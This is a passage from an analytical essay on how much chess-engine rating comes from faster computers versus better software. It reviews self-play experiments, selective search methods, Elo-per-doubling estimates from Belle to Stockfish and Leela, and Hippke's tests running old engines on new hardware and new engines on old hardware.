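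The data also limit the average gain per doubling of computing power. Dividing 37.6 points a year by 0.46 doublings a year gives about 81 points per doubling. If software contributed anything, the average over the sixty years was lower. Levy and Newborn's figures give 77, just under this limit. They predict a gain of 36 points a year from computing power, which leaves less than 2 for software.

Grace raises the same objection to a check that Levy and Newborn ran on their own estimate. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply made possible by faster hardware. This result supports their estimate only if software made roughly no progress over those eleven years, which Grace considers implausible. She adds that most of those programs were already rated above 2000, where the Belle matches had shown smaller gains per ply. The best programs had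 reached about 2000 by 1980, so well over half of the sixty-year record is in the range where the early rules had the least support.

Thompson and colleagues plotted rating against the logarithm of speed and found that ratings rose 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 73 per doubling. But the faster programs were mostly newer and had better software, so this figure includes some of the gains from software, and the regression alone can't show how much came from speed.

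### Which steps are mathematics

If b, k and T are constant, the straight line follows by algebra, but whether they are constant depends on facts about chess, computers and history.

The exponential growth of the search tree with depth is the best-supported part of the explanation. It follows from the rules of chess and the search method, and anyone with an engine can check it by counting nodes at successive depths. Historically, computer speed doubled at a roughly steady rate, which depended on what chip makers and sponsors did.

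A constant gain per ply is an empirical claim, and nothing in the rules of chess makes the twelfth ply worth as much as the sixth. There is reason to expect the gain to shrink eventually, because chess is finite and a player that no longer makes mistakes can't improve by looking further ahead. John Kominek, writing in the same TalkChess thread as Kaufman, argued that the early researchers, who could test only to eight or nine plies, were measuring the nearly straight middle part of an S-shaped curve. His games between versions of Stockfish at doubled node counts produced such a curve, in which the gain per doubling varied.

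The record fits a logarithmic link fairly well. In a regression of 31 programs by Thompson and colleagues, the logarithm of speed accounts for 88% of the variance in rating, with a typical error of 180 points. They also tried a power law, in which a given percentage increase in speed produces a fixed percentage increase in rating, and it accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. A more basic problem with the power law is that the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and shifting the scale would change every percentage increase in rating. In the logarithmic formula, a shift changes only the constant.

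A good fit still doesn't show that k stayed the same. The yearly gain depends only on the ratio k / (T × log b). If each extra ply adds fewer rating points but also takes less computing power to search, k and log b can fall in the same proportion and leave the line straight. Something like this happened when programmers gave up brute-force search.

### What selective search changes

The leading programs changed how they searched over the period. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) describes how, until the mid-1970s, most programs picked a few plausible moves in each position and ignored the rest. These selective programs often overlooked tactics, and brute-force programs overtook them once they could search five plies or more. Null-move pruning put selective programs ahead again in the early 1990s, and Deep Blue was probably the last of the great brute-force machines.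 The figures of 5.5 and 6 for b come from the brute-force era.

Null-move pruning assumes that making some move is better than passing. It saves time by searching the position after the pass to a depth reduced by an extra amount, usually written R. With eight plies left and an R of two, the engine searches only five plies after the pass, because the pass itself uses one. A larger R makes this test faster but more likely to miss a threat. The assumption fails when every available move makes the position worse, a situation called zugzwang that is common in endgames.

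David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured both the savings and the errors with their research engine, Genesis, on 138 tactical test positions.

| Reduction R | Nodes at depth 9 | Nodes at depth 10 | Growth for one ply | Solved at depth 9 | Solved at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 billion | 11.04 billion | 6.7 | 64 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.60 billion | 1.89 billion | 3.1 | 62 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.86 billion | 3.2 | 53 | 65 |

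Stronger pruning roughly halves the growth factor in this table. Growth over a single ply can be unrepresentative, though, because it alternates between odd and even depths. On a larger set of 869 positions, the tree with R = 2 grew 3.2-fold from depth 9 to 10 and 6.2-fold from 10 to 11, an average of 4.4. With R = 3, it grew a little over 3-fold both times.

The table also shows that a heavily pruned ten-ply search is less accurate than a lightly pruned one. In a test with 434 positions containing a forced checkmate in four moves, searched to eight plies, the engine found 433 of the mates with R = 1 but only 385 with R = 2. The time saved by pruning still makes up for these errors. With R = 3 at depth 10, Genesis solved 65 of the 138 positions, about the same as the 64 it solved with R = 1 at depth 9, and visited roughly half as many nodes. *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) describes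 the general idea as spending the time saved on more promising parts of the tree.

Late move reductions lowered the branching factor further. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, engines usually search the first three or four moves in a position to full depth and later moves to a reduced depth. If a move does better than expected in the reduced search, the engine searches it again at full depth. The method became popular in 2005, after the engines Fruit and Glaurung used it in open-source code.

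Modern engines make the reductions larger for later moves and deeper searches. For quiet moves in the engine Ethereal, the wiki gives the formula 0.78 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.47. This reduces the search of the twentieth move in a position by about 3.6 plies when ten plies remain and 4.4 when twenty remain. An engine that reports a depth of 20 has therefore searched most of the tree to a much smaller depth, and the branching factor changes as the search goes deeper.

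A rough calculation shows that the value of a ply must have fallen. An engine running on an ordinary desktop processor at 9.2 million positions per second visits about 1.7 billion positions in three minutes. With c = 1, it can search 12 plies deep if b is 6, and 31 plies deep if b is 2. If each of the 19 extra plies were still worth 200 points, the change in search method alone would have added about 3,750 points, far more than the whole rise from 1957 to 2020.

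In *Computer Chess Strength*, another TalkChess thread, jack512 asked whether 100 points per doubling still held. Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, a leading program of the 1980s, estimated that an additional ply adds about 50 points. He noted that searching one ply deeper now often takes less than twice the time, and that doubling the time typically gains 50 to 70 points, with the gain decreasing as the time grows. Hyatt gave no data for these estimates, but they are consistent with each other. At 50 points per ply, gains of 50 to 70 points per doubling correspond to branching factors between 2.0 and 1.6.

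Since the early 1980s, the gain from an extra ply had fallen from 250 points to 50, but the number of doublings in computing power needed to search it had also fallen, from 2.46 to one or slightly less. The gain per doubling therefore dropped much less than the gain per ply. At the long-run pace of 0.46 doublings a year, a brute-force program with b = 6 gains one ply every five and a half years, which adds 36 points a year if a ply is worth 200. A selective program with b = 2 gains a ply about every two years, which adds only 23 points a year at 50 points a ply. SSDF's top rating rose by about 52 points a year from 1985 to 2007, while programmers were making this change, so either computers sped up much faster than the long-run average in those years or a large share of the gain came from the new search methods.

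## Measuring how much rating a faster computer buys

A controlled match can isolate the effect of speed, which is mixed with the effect of better software in the historical record. A tester plays two copies of the same engine against each other, giving one half as much thinking time as the other. The copies are otherwise identical, so the score depends only on the extra time and on luck.

### Building a ladder of matches

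The tester converts the score to rating points with the Elo formula. In one match between copies of the engine Houdini 3, the faster copy examined about 16 million positions per move and the slower one about 8 million. The faster copy won 262 games, drew 670 and lost 68, so it scored 597 points out of 1,000, which corresponds to a lead of 68 rating points. The tester then halves both speeds, so that the copy with 8 million positions plays one with 4 million, and continues until the engine is very weak. If the link between speed and strength were exactly logarithmic, the faster copy would have the same rating lead in every match.

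The tester can limit time, positions searched or search depth. A time limit is closest to tournament play, but it makes the result depend on the computer and on how the engine manages its clock. A limit on positions per move or on depth lets anyone repeat the test on a different machine. With a depth limit, the tester also needs the effective branching factor to convert plies into doublings of computing power.

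"Fixed depth" is also ambiguous, as Heinz (2000) pointed out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. It can mean a pure brute-force search, but more often it means that the engine runs its usual selective search and stops after a given round.

Other settings can distort the result. Both copies need the same amount of memory for stored positions, and they should play each opening twice with colours reversed. Without a varied set of openings, they may repeat nearly the same game many times, so a thousand games would provide much less information than a thousand distinct ones.

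The number of games matters most. The earlier formula for the margin of error treats every game as a win or a loss. Draws make the score less variable. If w is the share of wins and d the share of draws, the 95% margin is

margin = 340 × √(w + d/4 − E²) / (E × (1 − E) × √n).

For the Houdini match, this gives a margin of error of 12 points either way, compared with 22 from the simpler formula. Detecting a change in the gain takes more games than measuring the gain, because the errors of two matches combine. To distinguish a gain of 80 points from one of 68 with 95% confidence, a tester would need at least 2,000 games on each rung.

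### The Belle experiments

Researchers first tried to relate computing power to strength by comparing different programs. In 1978 Gillogly plotted strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale, and Newborn compared the number of positions that various programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results. Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling comes from this kind of comparison, which can overstate the effect of speed by including some of the gains from software.

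Ken Thompson removed that problem by having Belle, then the world computer champion, play against itself. In his first experiment, published in 1982, he used versions that searched to fixed depths of three to eight plies. Each version played 20 games against the next. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, a gap of 241 rating points, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. Over all five matches, each extra ply added an average of 246 points, with no sign that the gains were shrinking.

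Twenty games are far too few to measure a single step precisely. The gap of 241 points has a standard error of 97, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 430 points. The fall from 241 to 168 is well within the margin of error. The average of 246 is more reliable, but its 95% margin is still about 85 points either way.

In the second experiment, published in 1983, Condon and Thompson had each of the six versions, from four to nine plies, play 20 games against every other, for a total of 300 games. Ratings rose by an average of 217 points per ply. Each version's rating was now based on 100 games, but the most uneven pairings added little information. At 217 points per ply, the four-ply version would score on average about one point in 500 games against the nine-ply version.

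In the second experiment, the gains did seem to shrink. Condon and Thompson wrote that ratings rose by the expected 250 points per ply between four and six plies, but more slowly than predicted beyond that. Grace, drawing on Levy and Newborn's book, places the slowdown above 2000 Elo and seven plies. Heinz considers the experiment only a slight hint of shrinking gains, because the results were not statistically significant.

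Accounts of Newborn's results also differ. In his 1997 book on Deep Blue, rating rises almost linearly with search depth up to about 2500. But according to Grace, his earlier book with Levy reports that he studied further plies and found a slowdown similar to Thompson's, though it doesn't say how fast the slowdown was. Matches of 20 games were too short to show whether it began at 2000 or 2500.

Thompson expected the curve to level off. In an oral history recorded in February 2005, he recalled that his measurements came from the steep part of the curve, where he could not see the bend. He estimated at the time that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. He put Belle at about 2300 with eight plies. Reaching even Fischer's record rating of 2785 would take only 100 to 120 points from each of the four or five extra plies, so he was apparently already assuming that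 the gain per ply would fall by half.

### Repeating the test with other engines

Heinz collected the other self-play tests published before 2000. Most agree with Belle on the size of the gain:

- The Hitech team played 1,056 games between versions of its machine, and each extra ply between four and nine added 195 points on average. In Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, each ply added 232.
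- Schaeffer's program Phoenix gained 228 points per ply in matches of 20 games.
- Mysliwietz doubled the number of processors running his program Zugzwang nine times. Each doubling of speed added an average of 109 points.
- Szabo and Szabo played 6,882 games with TechMate on two Atari home computers. They found 156 points per doubling of time and a slight decline at longer times, where they had the fewest games.

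The figures for Hitech and Lotech suggest that search helps a program more when its judgement is poorer, but each pairing had only 16 games.

These tests gave little support to the common expectation that deeper search brings smaller gains. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, reported that a program searching one ply deeper scored roughly 80% of the points, a lead of about 240 rating points. They ran 480 games with their program, The Turk, at three to nine plies. From six plies onwards, the deeper version's score increased with depth. In Othello and checkers, however, the benefit of each extra ply clearly shrank.

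Junghanns and colleagues still believed that the gains in chess must be shrinking. They argued that the programs made so many errors, and played such long games against themselves, that the effect remained hidden. Presumably, the deeper searcher in such a game has many chances to profit from a mistake. Heinz was not convinced that this argument would survive rigorous statistical testing.

Heinz had a simpler explanation, which was that no one had played enough games to detect shrinking gains. He estimated that a test needed at least 1,000 games per match. If the deeper-searching version scores 75% and draws are ignored, the 95% margin of error is about ±176 rating points for a 20-game match, ±88 for an 80-game match like The Turk's, and ±25 for a 1,000-game match.

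### Shrinking gains in Fritz 6

Heinz then ran such a test for months on several ordinary PCs, using Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He switched off learning and endgame databases. The engines took their openings from a large book and played each one from both sides. In a trial of 2,500 games between identical copies searching eight plies, White scored 51.4%, so the openings were close to fair.

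The main experiment had seven matches and 14,650 games.

| Depths in plies | Games | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
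| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The first two gains exceed each of the last four with 95% confidence. Fritz 6's gain was therefore not constant over the whole range, although where and how fast it declined is less certain. As the depth increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more often, but it did not lose more often.

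These are gains per ply, so the gain per doubling also depends on how much more computation each extra ply required. Heinz reported no position counts. If Fritz's search grew by a factor of 3 to 4.4 with each ply, as in Genesis with null-move pruning, a ply would take 1.6 to 2.1 doublings. The gain per doubling would then be roughly 75 to 100 points in the first match and roughly 40 to 55 in the last.

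Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on what the tester holds constant. A contributor quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* argues that 6 v 5 plies should be compared with 12 v 10, because in both cases the deeper side searches 20% further. By that standard, Fritz shows no decline, since its two steps from 10 to 12 plies add up to 185 points, more than the 159 for 6 v 5. But searching 20% deeper takes two extra plies at depth 10 and only one at depth 5, so it needs far more computing power. The link between speed and rating is better measured by comparing equal multiples of computing power, and by that measure the gains do shrink if each ply multiplies the work by about the same factor.

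### Counting changes of best move

Deep search can be studied more quickly without playing games. In 1985 Newborn proposed counting how often an engine's preferred move changes when it searches one ply deeper. He assumed that the new choice is usually better, so an engine that often changes its choice should be gaining strength. He tested this by having Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies. The results agreed closely with those of Thompson's matches.

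In deeper tests for *Crafty Goes Deep* (1997), Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's engine Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. Unexpectedly, the rate of new best moves stayed at about 15% to 17% from the ninth ply to the fourteenth, according to Heinz. He confirmed the pattern in *DarkThought Goes Deep* (1998), using his own engine to search 343 corrected positions to 14 plies. He later extended the searches to 16 plies and still found a rate of roughly 15%.

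A steady rate of best-move changes doesn't mean a steady gain in rating. Heinz found that only 30% to 50% of the new best moves were ones the engine had never preferred at an earlier depth. The rest were moves it had preferred earlier and then dropped. If a further ply changed the best move in 15% of positions, it therefore produced a completely new choice in only about 5% to 8% of positions. Even then, the old and new moves might be equally good.

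Some of the changes come from the search method itself. An engine's preference can alternate between odd and even depths, depending on which side makes the last move in the search. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (Heinz, 1999) found that changes were less frequent in positions with less material, nearly all because engines returned less often to the move they had chosen two plies shallower. The rate also varies by engine. *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* (Heinz, 1999) reported that at 14 plies, Crafty's rate in opening positions was still around 20%, while DarkThought's was close to 13%.

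A much larger count, in Schröder's *The law of diminishing returns* (2002), appears to contradict these results. It covers 113,768 searches by his engine Rebel during self-play. Rebel's best move changed in 38.9% of cases at the second ply, 18.6% at the ninth, 5.7% at the fourteenth and less than 2% from the seventeenth onwards. Schröder took this as evidence of sharply diminishing returns.

But Rebel reached the fourteenth ply in only 6,911 of its searches. Those 6,911 probably included many endgames and positions with few sensible moves, where deep searches take less time and the best move is often clear early. Crafty and DarkThought searched every position in their sets to the full depth. So part of the fall in Rebel's rate may be due to easier positions at the higher depths.

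In a 2007 study of more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, Guid and Bratko used Crafty, Rybka and Shredder and found that the pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search depends on the value of the position and the quality of the engine's evaluation. That would help to explain why different engines and position sets produce different curves. Counting how often an engine changes its best move shows that deeper search keeps affecting its choices, but only games show how many rating points those changes add. Fritz's gain per ply fell by more than a quarter between the 9 v 8 and 12 v 11 matches, while at the same depths the rates at which Crafty and DarkThought changed their best moves stayed almost the same.

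### The Houdini and Stockfish ladders

Faster computers later allowed testers to build much longer ladders. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a TalkChess thread, Laskos measured 13 successive doublings with Houdini 3, playing about 5,000 games on each of the lowest six rungs and at least about 1,000 on each of the others. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, with a CCRL rating of 3302, and worked down from there. He played 100 games on the top rung and 1,000 on each rung in the lower half. The two ladders have nearly the same speeds, so one table can show both.

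| Positions per move, faster copy | Gain over half speed, Houdini 3 | Gain over half speed, Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 | – |
| 8,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 16,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 32,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 64,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 128,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 256,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 512,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 1.0 million | 115 | 108 |
| 2.0 million | 93 | 35 |
| 4.1 million | 79 | 28 |
| 8.2 million | 78 | 20 |
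| 16.4 million | 68 | 14 |

(The speeds are Houdini's. Stockfish's are about 7% higher.)

For Houdini, the gain falls almost without interruption, from 303 points to 68. The error margins are about 11 to 13 points at both ends of the ladder, so the decline is clear, but the gains on the last three rungs are too close together to show its exact pace. A single engine's rating therefore does not follow a strict logarithmic rule over a range this wide, and "100 points per doubling" describes only a small part of the curve.

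Stockfish's results are much less regular. One step gains 53 points, for example, while the next, at half the speed, gains 175. With 1,000 games, the margin of error on each step is only about 25 points, so chance alone can't explain the difference. If Hippke halved the thinking time at every step, the slowest copy had about half a millisecond per move, and small timing delays could have affected its results.

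Adding up the gains from four doublings at a time smooths out these swings. From about 4,000 to 64,000 positions per move, the two engines gained almost the same amount, 904 points for Houdini and 899 for Stockfish. From 64,000 to one million, Houdini gained 541 and Stockfish 403. From one million to 16 million, Houdini gained 318, more than three times Stockfish's 97.

The top of the Stockfish ladder probably understates the gain from a faster computer. The last step, a gain of 14 points, comes from 100 games. Its margin of error is about 35 to 70 points, depending on how many games were drawn, so the result is compatible with no gain or with a gain of about 50 points. The command that Hippke published also does not specify a set of openings. If the engines began every game from the starting position, they may have drawn more often and repeated some games move for move.

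A test by Stockfish's developers supports the same conclusion. Uski's *SMP SF Formula* quotes the result of a match between Stockfish running on eight processor threads and a copy running on one, played before the engine adopted neural-network evaluation. The eight-thread copy won 476 games, drew 521 and lost 3, a lead of 179 rating points with a margin of error of 14. If one thread examined 1.5 million positions per second, the single-thread copy examined about 3 million per move. Hippke's top three steps cover roughly the same range but add up to only 62 points. Eight threads are usually less than eight times as effective as one, so a true eightfold speedup should have gained at least 179 points.

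Laskos also gave a rule of thumb for Houdini. If the slower copy examines N positions per move, doubling its speed adds about

18,100 / (ln N)²

rating points. The formula gives 124 points at 180,000 positions per move, the number that a computer examining 1,000 per second reaches in three minutes. At the 1.7 billion that an ordinary desktop processor can examine in the same time, it gives 40. The average over the doublings in between is a little over 70 points, close to the 73 that Thompson and colleagues found across the historical record. The match may be a coincidence, since their figure includes better software and the formula extrapolates well past the fastest copy that Laskos tested. But it does show how an average of about 70 can conceal a gain that falls by two thirds.

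Not every engine shows the same decline. Schröder tested ProDeo, a later engine of his, and posted the results under the name Rebel in *Diminishing return*. The copy searching 15 plies took twice as long as the one searching 14 and was 93 points stronger. The match had only 101 games, and he acknowledged that the rating difference was uncertain. Ignoring draws, the margin of error is about 70 points.

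For the strongest recent engines, reported gains are much smaller. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, based on more than 110,000 games, found that each doubling of the positions searched per move added less until the curve was almost flat, though it had only a few hundred games at 256 million positions per move. Lc0, also called Leela, evaluates each position with a large neural network and examines far fewer positions. In August 2018 Cscuile, in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that Lc0 gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 positions per move. In March 2026 Blass, a forum member, estimated in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the gain for top chess engines had fallen to almost zero, from about 70 points in the past. The high share of draws between top engines makes such gains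 hard to interpret.

### Why self-play exaggerates the gain

Games between programs with similar strengths may exaggerate rating gaps, and two copies of one engine are as similar as opponents can be. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, noted that the copy that searches deeper finds everything the other finds and a little more. He expected the same speedup to add fewer rating points against a range of other engines, and fewer still against humans.

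Comparing two versions of Stockfish shows how much self-play can exaggerate rating differences. In the developers' self-play tests, Stockfish 13 is 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3. On CCRL's list, where both played many other engines, the difference is 379 points, so self-play stretched the gap by a factor of about 1.7. Shrinking Houdini's gain at the top rung in the same proportion would reduce it from 68 points to 41. This is only a rough guide, because the Stockfish gap comes from changes in software, and self-play may not exaggerate gains from extra time by the same factor.

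Tests against mixed opponents avoid the problem but take longer. In one test, the engine Gaviota 0.85.1 played 200 games against each of ten other engines, with one minute per game plus one second per move. The tester then repeated the matches with two, four and eight times as much time for Gaviota alone. Its rating rose by 83, 85 and 77 points with each successive doubling. Each rating had a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so the slightly smaller last gain is within the error. These gains are as large as some self-play figures, perhaps because Gaviota was much weaker than the best engines of its day and had more to gain from deeper search.

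SSDF's records provide a less controlled comparison. In 2008 SSDF doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved from a 32-bit to a 64-bit system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Treating this as an eightfold increase in computing power gives 40 points per doubling, or slightly less if the effect of the 64-bit system is excluded. Grace used estimates of 30 to 60 points for each doubling of cores and about 30 for the 64-bit system, which left only 0 to 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. The range is wide because she took those estimates from another list and subtracted them from a single total.

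Adding up many small gaps may introduce another error. Uri Blass suggested in Laskos's thread that a match between copies whose speeds differ by a factor of four might show a smaller gap than two separate doublings added together. Laskos thought the opposite was more likely, and argued that small steps are safest because the exact shape of the rating formula hardly matters when the players are close in strength. The Belle experiments gave 246 points per ply when only neighbouring depths played each other and 217 when all depths did, which is consistent with Blass's suggestion. But the two experiments covered slightly different depths, and the 29-point difference is much smaller than the margin of error.

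### The Deep Blue planning figure and the range of estimates

Designers of chess machines would plan for different hardware speeds depending on which figure they chose. According to Thompson and colleagues, the Deep Blue team expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed when it planned the hardware to beat Kasparov. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so this is 60 points per doubling. At that rate, a machine needs to be about 32 times as fast to gain 300 points, compared with eight times as fast under Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling.

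Sixty points is well below the results from Belle and Zugzwang, but close to what later engines gained at several million positions per move. It was a sensible estimate for a machine that was already strong, because a more optimistic one would have left the designers with too little computing power.

The table below puts the main results on a common scale. It converts plies into doublings using a branching factor of 5.5 for Belle and Hitech and, for Fritz, the range of 3 to 4.4 used above. The Stockfish 8 figures are averages over the lowest and highest four steps. Nearly all the self-play figures probably overstate the gain against other opponents.

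| Engine or source | Year | Range and type of test | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, neighbouring depths | 1982 | 3 to 8 plies, self-play | about 100 |
| Belle, all depths | 1983 | 4 to 9 plies, self-play | about 88 |
| TechMate | 1988 | increasing time, self-play | 156 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4 to 9 plies, self-play | about 79 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | nine doublings of speed, self-play | 109 |
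| Deep Blue team | 1995 | planning estimate | 60 |
| Fritz 6 | 2000 | 5 to 12 plies, self-play | 75–100, falling to 40–55 |
| SSDF's hardware change | 2008 | eightfold hardware, mixed opponents | about 40 |
| Houdini 3 | 2013 | 2,000 to 16 million positions per move, self-play | 303, falling to 68 |
| Gaviota 0.85.1 | undated | one to eight times the base time, mixed opponents | 77–85 |
| Leela | 2018 | above 400,000 positions per move | 1–7 |
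| Stockfish before neural networks | by 2020 | one to eight threads, self-play | about 60 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2021 | 4,000 to 17 million positions per move, self-play | 225, falling to 24 |

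## Separating the gains of hardware from those of software

For sixty years, computers got faster while programmers improved the chess programs that ran on them. Estimates of how much of the rise in ratings came from faster computers range from 23%, based on games between an old engine and a new one, to 88%, based on a regression on the historical record. Much of the difference comes from what each calculation counts as hardware.

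### What the regression measures

If N is the number of positions examined per second, the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to the ratings of 31 programs is

R = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(N).

The slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in speed has a standard error of 16 points. Speed accounts for 88% of the variance in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to all other factors, such as algorithmic improvements that didn't depend on computing power.

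Because the faster programs were mostly newer, the slope also includes gains from software. Suppose that hardware adds h points for each tenfold increase in speed and better software adds s points a year. In the data, a program ten times as fast as another was on average about 6.3 years newer. (Speed grew by 0.14 a year in base-10 logarithms, and the year accounts for 88% of the variance in that logarithm, which gives 0.88/0.14.) The faster program therefore had the benefit of 6.3 years of software improvements, and the slope of the regression is about

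h + 6.3 × s.

This slope reveals little about hardware, because it would be almost the same if speed had no effect. If h were zero and software supplied the whole rise of 37.6 points a year, the regression would still give a slope of 37.6 × 6.3, or about 237 points per tenfold increase in speed, and speed would still account for up to 88% of the variance. The actual results are 242 points and 88%. The regression alone therefore can't rule out that speed has no effect, though self-play matches do.

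Thompson and colleagues were aware of this kind of objection and base their case for causality on evidence beyond the regression. They point to experiments by engineers, such as weather forecasters, who can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. They also argue that organisations would not have spent rapidly growing sums on computing power unless it improved results. They allow that chess after 1997 may be an exception, because spending on chess computers fell and programmers may have had less need to prove that extra speed helped. These are good reasons to believe that speed adds strength, but they don't show that it adds 242 points per tenfold increase.

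A further test in their supplement removes the shared trend by comparing changes in rating with changes in speed. The slope falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in speed, or 28 per doubling, with a standard error of 55 and a 95% interval from about −15 to 200. Changes in speed account for only 3% of the variance. Thompson and colleagues note that the test is harsh, because it counts only immediate gains and programmers may need time to exploit a faster machine. The result is also hard to interpret because the test uses 82 observations, while the main regression has 31, and the test's typical error is 1,767 rating points, far too large for a plausible difference between successive programs.

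Thompson and colleagues conclude that half or more of the improvement in each field came from computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". The 88% is easier to accept if it includes those algorithm changes, but it then combines the gains from hardware with an unknown amount from software.

### Old engines on new computers

A more direct approach is to run an old engine on a new computer. Hippke did this with Rebel 6.0, a strong commercial program of the mid-1990s. He would also have accepted Fritz, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software, whereas Rebel's author had released a converted version that could.

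Rebel first lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish 14. Losing every game shows that the rating gap is large but not how large, so Hippke rented a server and ran another 1,911 games, against Stockfish 13 instead. Rebel drew 18, always with White, and lost the rest. By the Elo formula, a score of nine points out of 1,911 corresponds to a gap of 930 rating points. Hippke reported 941, with a margin of error of 63.

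He took Stockfish 13's rating at this speed as 3630, which puts Rebel at 2689. SSDF had rated Rebel at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, so the faster computer added 274 points. Stockfish 13 on the server is 1215 points above Rebel on the Pentium. By this measure, hardware accounts for 23% of the gain and software for 77%.

The server gave Rebel about 200 times as much computing power as the Pentium, or 7.6 doublings. Rebel's gain of 274 points therefore works out to 36 points per doubling, about half of the 73 from the regression. A lower figure makes sense, because Rebel's gain includes no improvements in software.

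This estimate is rough. The 2415 comes from SSDF's December 1996 list, published before SSDF lowered its whole scale by 100 points to match human ratings. If that correction applies here, Rebel started from 2315 and gained 374 points, which is 49 points per doubling and 28% of the total.

The speedup is also uncertain. Hippke gives 17.5 million positions per move, but his time limit allowed only about 2.1 seconds per move, or about 3 million positions at 1.5 million per second for each game. The speedup would then be about 35-fold, but Stockfish's assumed rating of 3630 would probably also be too high. Rebel's gain reaches 73 points per doubling only if both corrections apply and Stockfish's rating stays at 3630.

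Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, the speed at which good desktop processors ran the engine rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times as much computing power, but needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

Hippke divided the 189-point gain from hardware by Stockfish 13's lead over Stockfish 3, which is 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in self-play, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. But both leads come from games on equal hardware, so they include only the gains from software. The total should also include the gain from hardware, which makes it 568 or 820 points and reduces hardware's share to 33% or 23%.

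The two Stockfish results are also somewhat inconsistent. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so if each doubling adds no more than the one before, the first three should close at least 60% of the gap. In Hippke's test they closed only 30 to 50%. He used fast games of 30 seconds or less and thought a useful result needed at least 100 games, so short matches may explain some of the mismatch.

Hardware's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 at 20,000 positions per move played about level with Rebel at 16 million. The newer software was therefore equivalent to an 800-fold increase in speed, or 9.6 doublings, compared with 7.6 from the hardware. Hardware contributed 44% of the progress since Rebel when measured in doublings, but 23% when measured in rating points. The share in rating points is smaller because the extra speed went to Rebel, which gained little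 from it.

### New engines on old computers

Hippke had earlier estimated, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), that a modern version of Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486-DX4, a PC processor from 1994. Three years after that processor's release, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* identifies the engine as Stockfish 8, which has a rating of about 3400 under tournament conditions on modern hardware. Hippke estimated that it would still reach about 3000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997.

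Hippke estimated these ratings by slowing the engine down on a modern PC and using benchmarks to find the equivalent old machine. The conversion probably overstates the old machines' speed by a factor of about two, because they examine fewer positions per instruction. Correcting for this would make the date a year or two later. Hippke also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory for stored positions, far more than an ordinary PC of 1994 had, though he found that memory has little effect on strength.

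A comparison with Deep Blue gives a very large estimate of the gains from software. Stockfish 9 examines about 5,600 positions per second on a 150 MHz Pentium, a faster processor than the 486. Deep Blue examined 200 million, more than 35,000 times as many. But Deep Blue relied on brute force when PC programs already searched selectively, so much of this ratio reflects a difference in design that existed in 1997.

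Regan describes an actual match in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat one from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast. A factor of fifty is 5.6 doublings, so software improved by the equivalent of more than 0.56 doublings of hardware speed a year. The speed of chess computers grew by an average of 0.46 doublings a year.

Rating lists that test all engines on equal hardware provide another check. Grace compared two versions of Rybka on CCRL's list. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2892, and Rybka 4.1 was rated 3102, a gain of 210 points from software alone (her text gives 204). By 2013 the leading engine on the same number of processors, a version of Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. That gain averages about 37 points a year, but nearly all of it came in a single jump, so Grace was reluctant to extend the rate to other periods.

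She used the comparison to support her doubts about Levy and Newborn's account of 1978 to 1989, in which software contributed almost nothing to the gains. She concluded that the estimates are very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of all progress.

### Why the record is straight when each engine's curve bends

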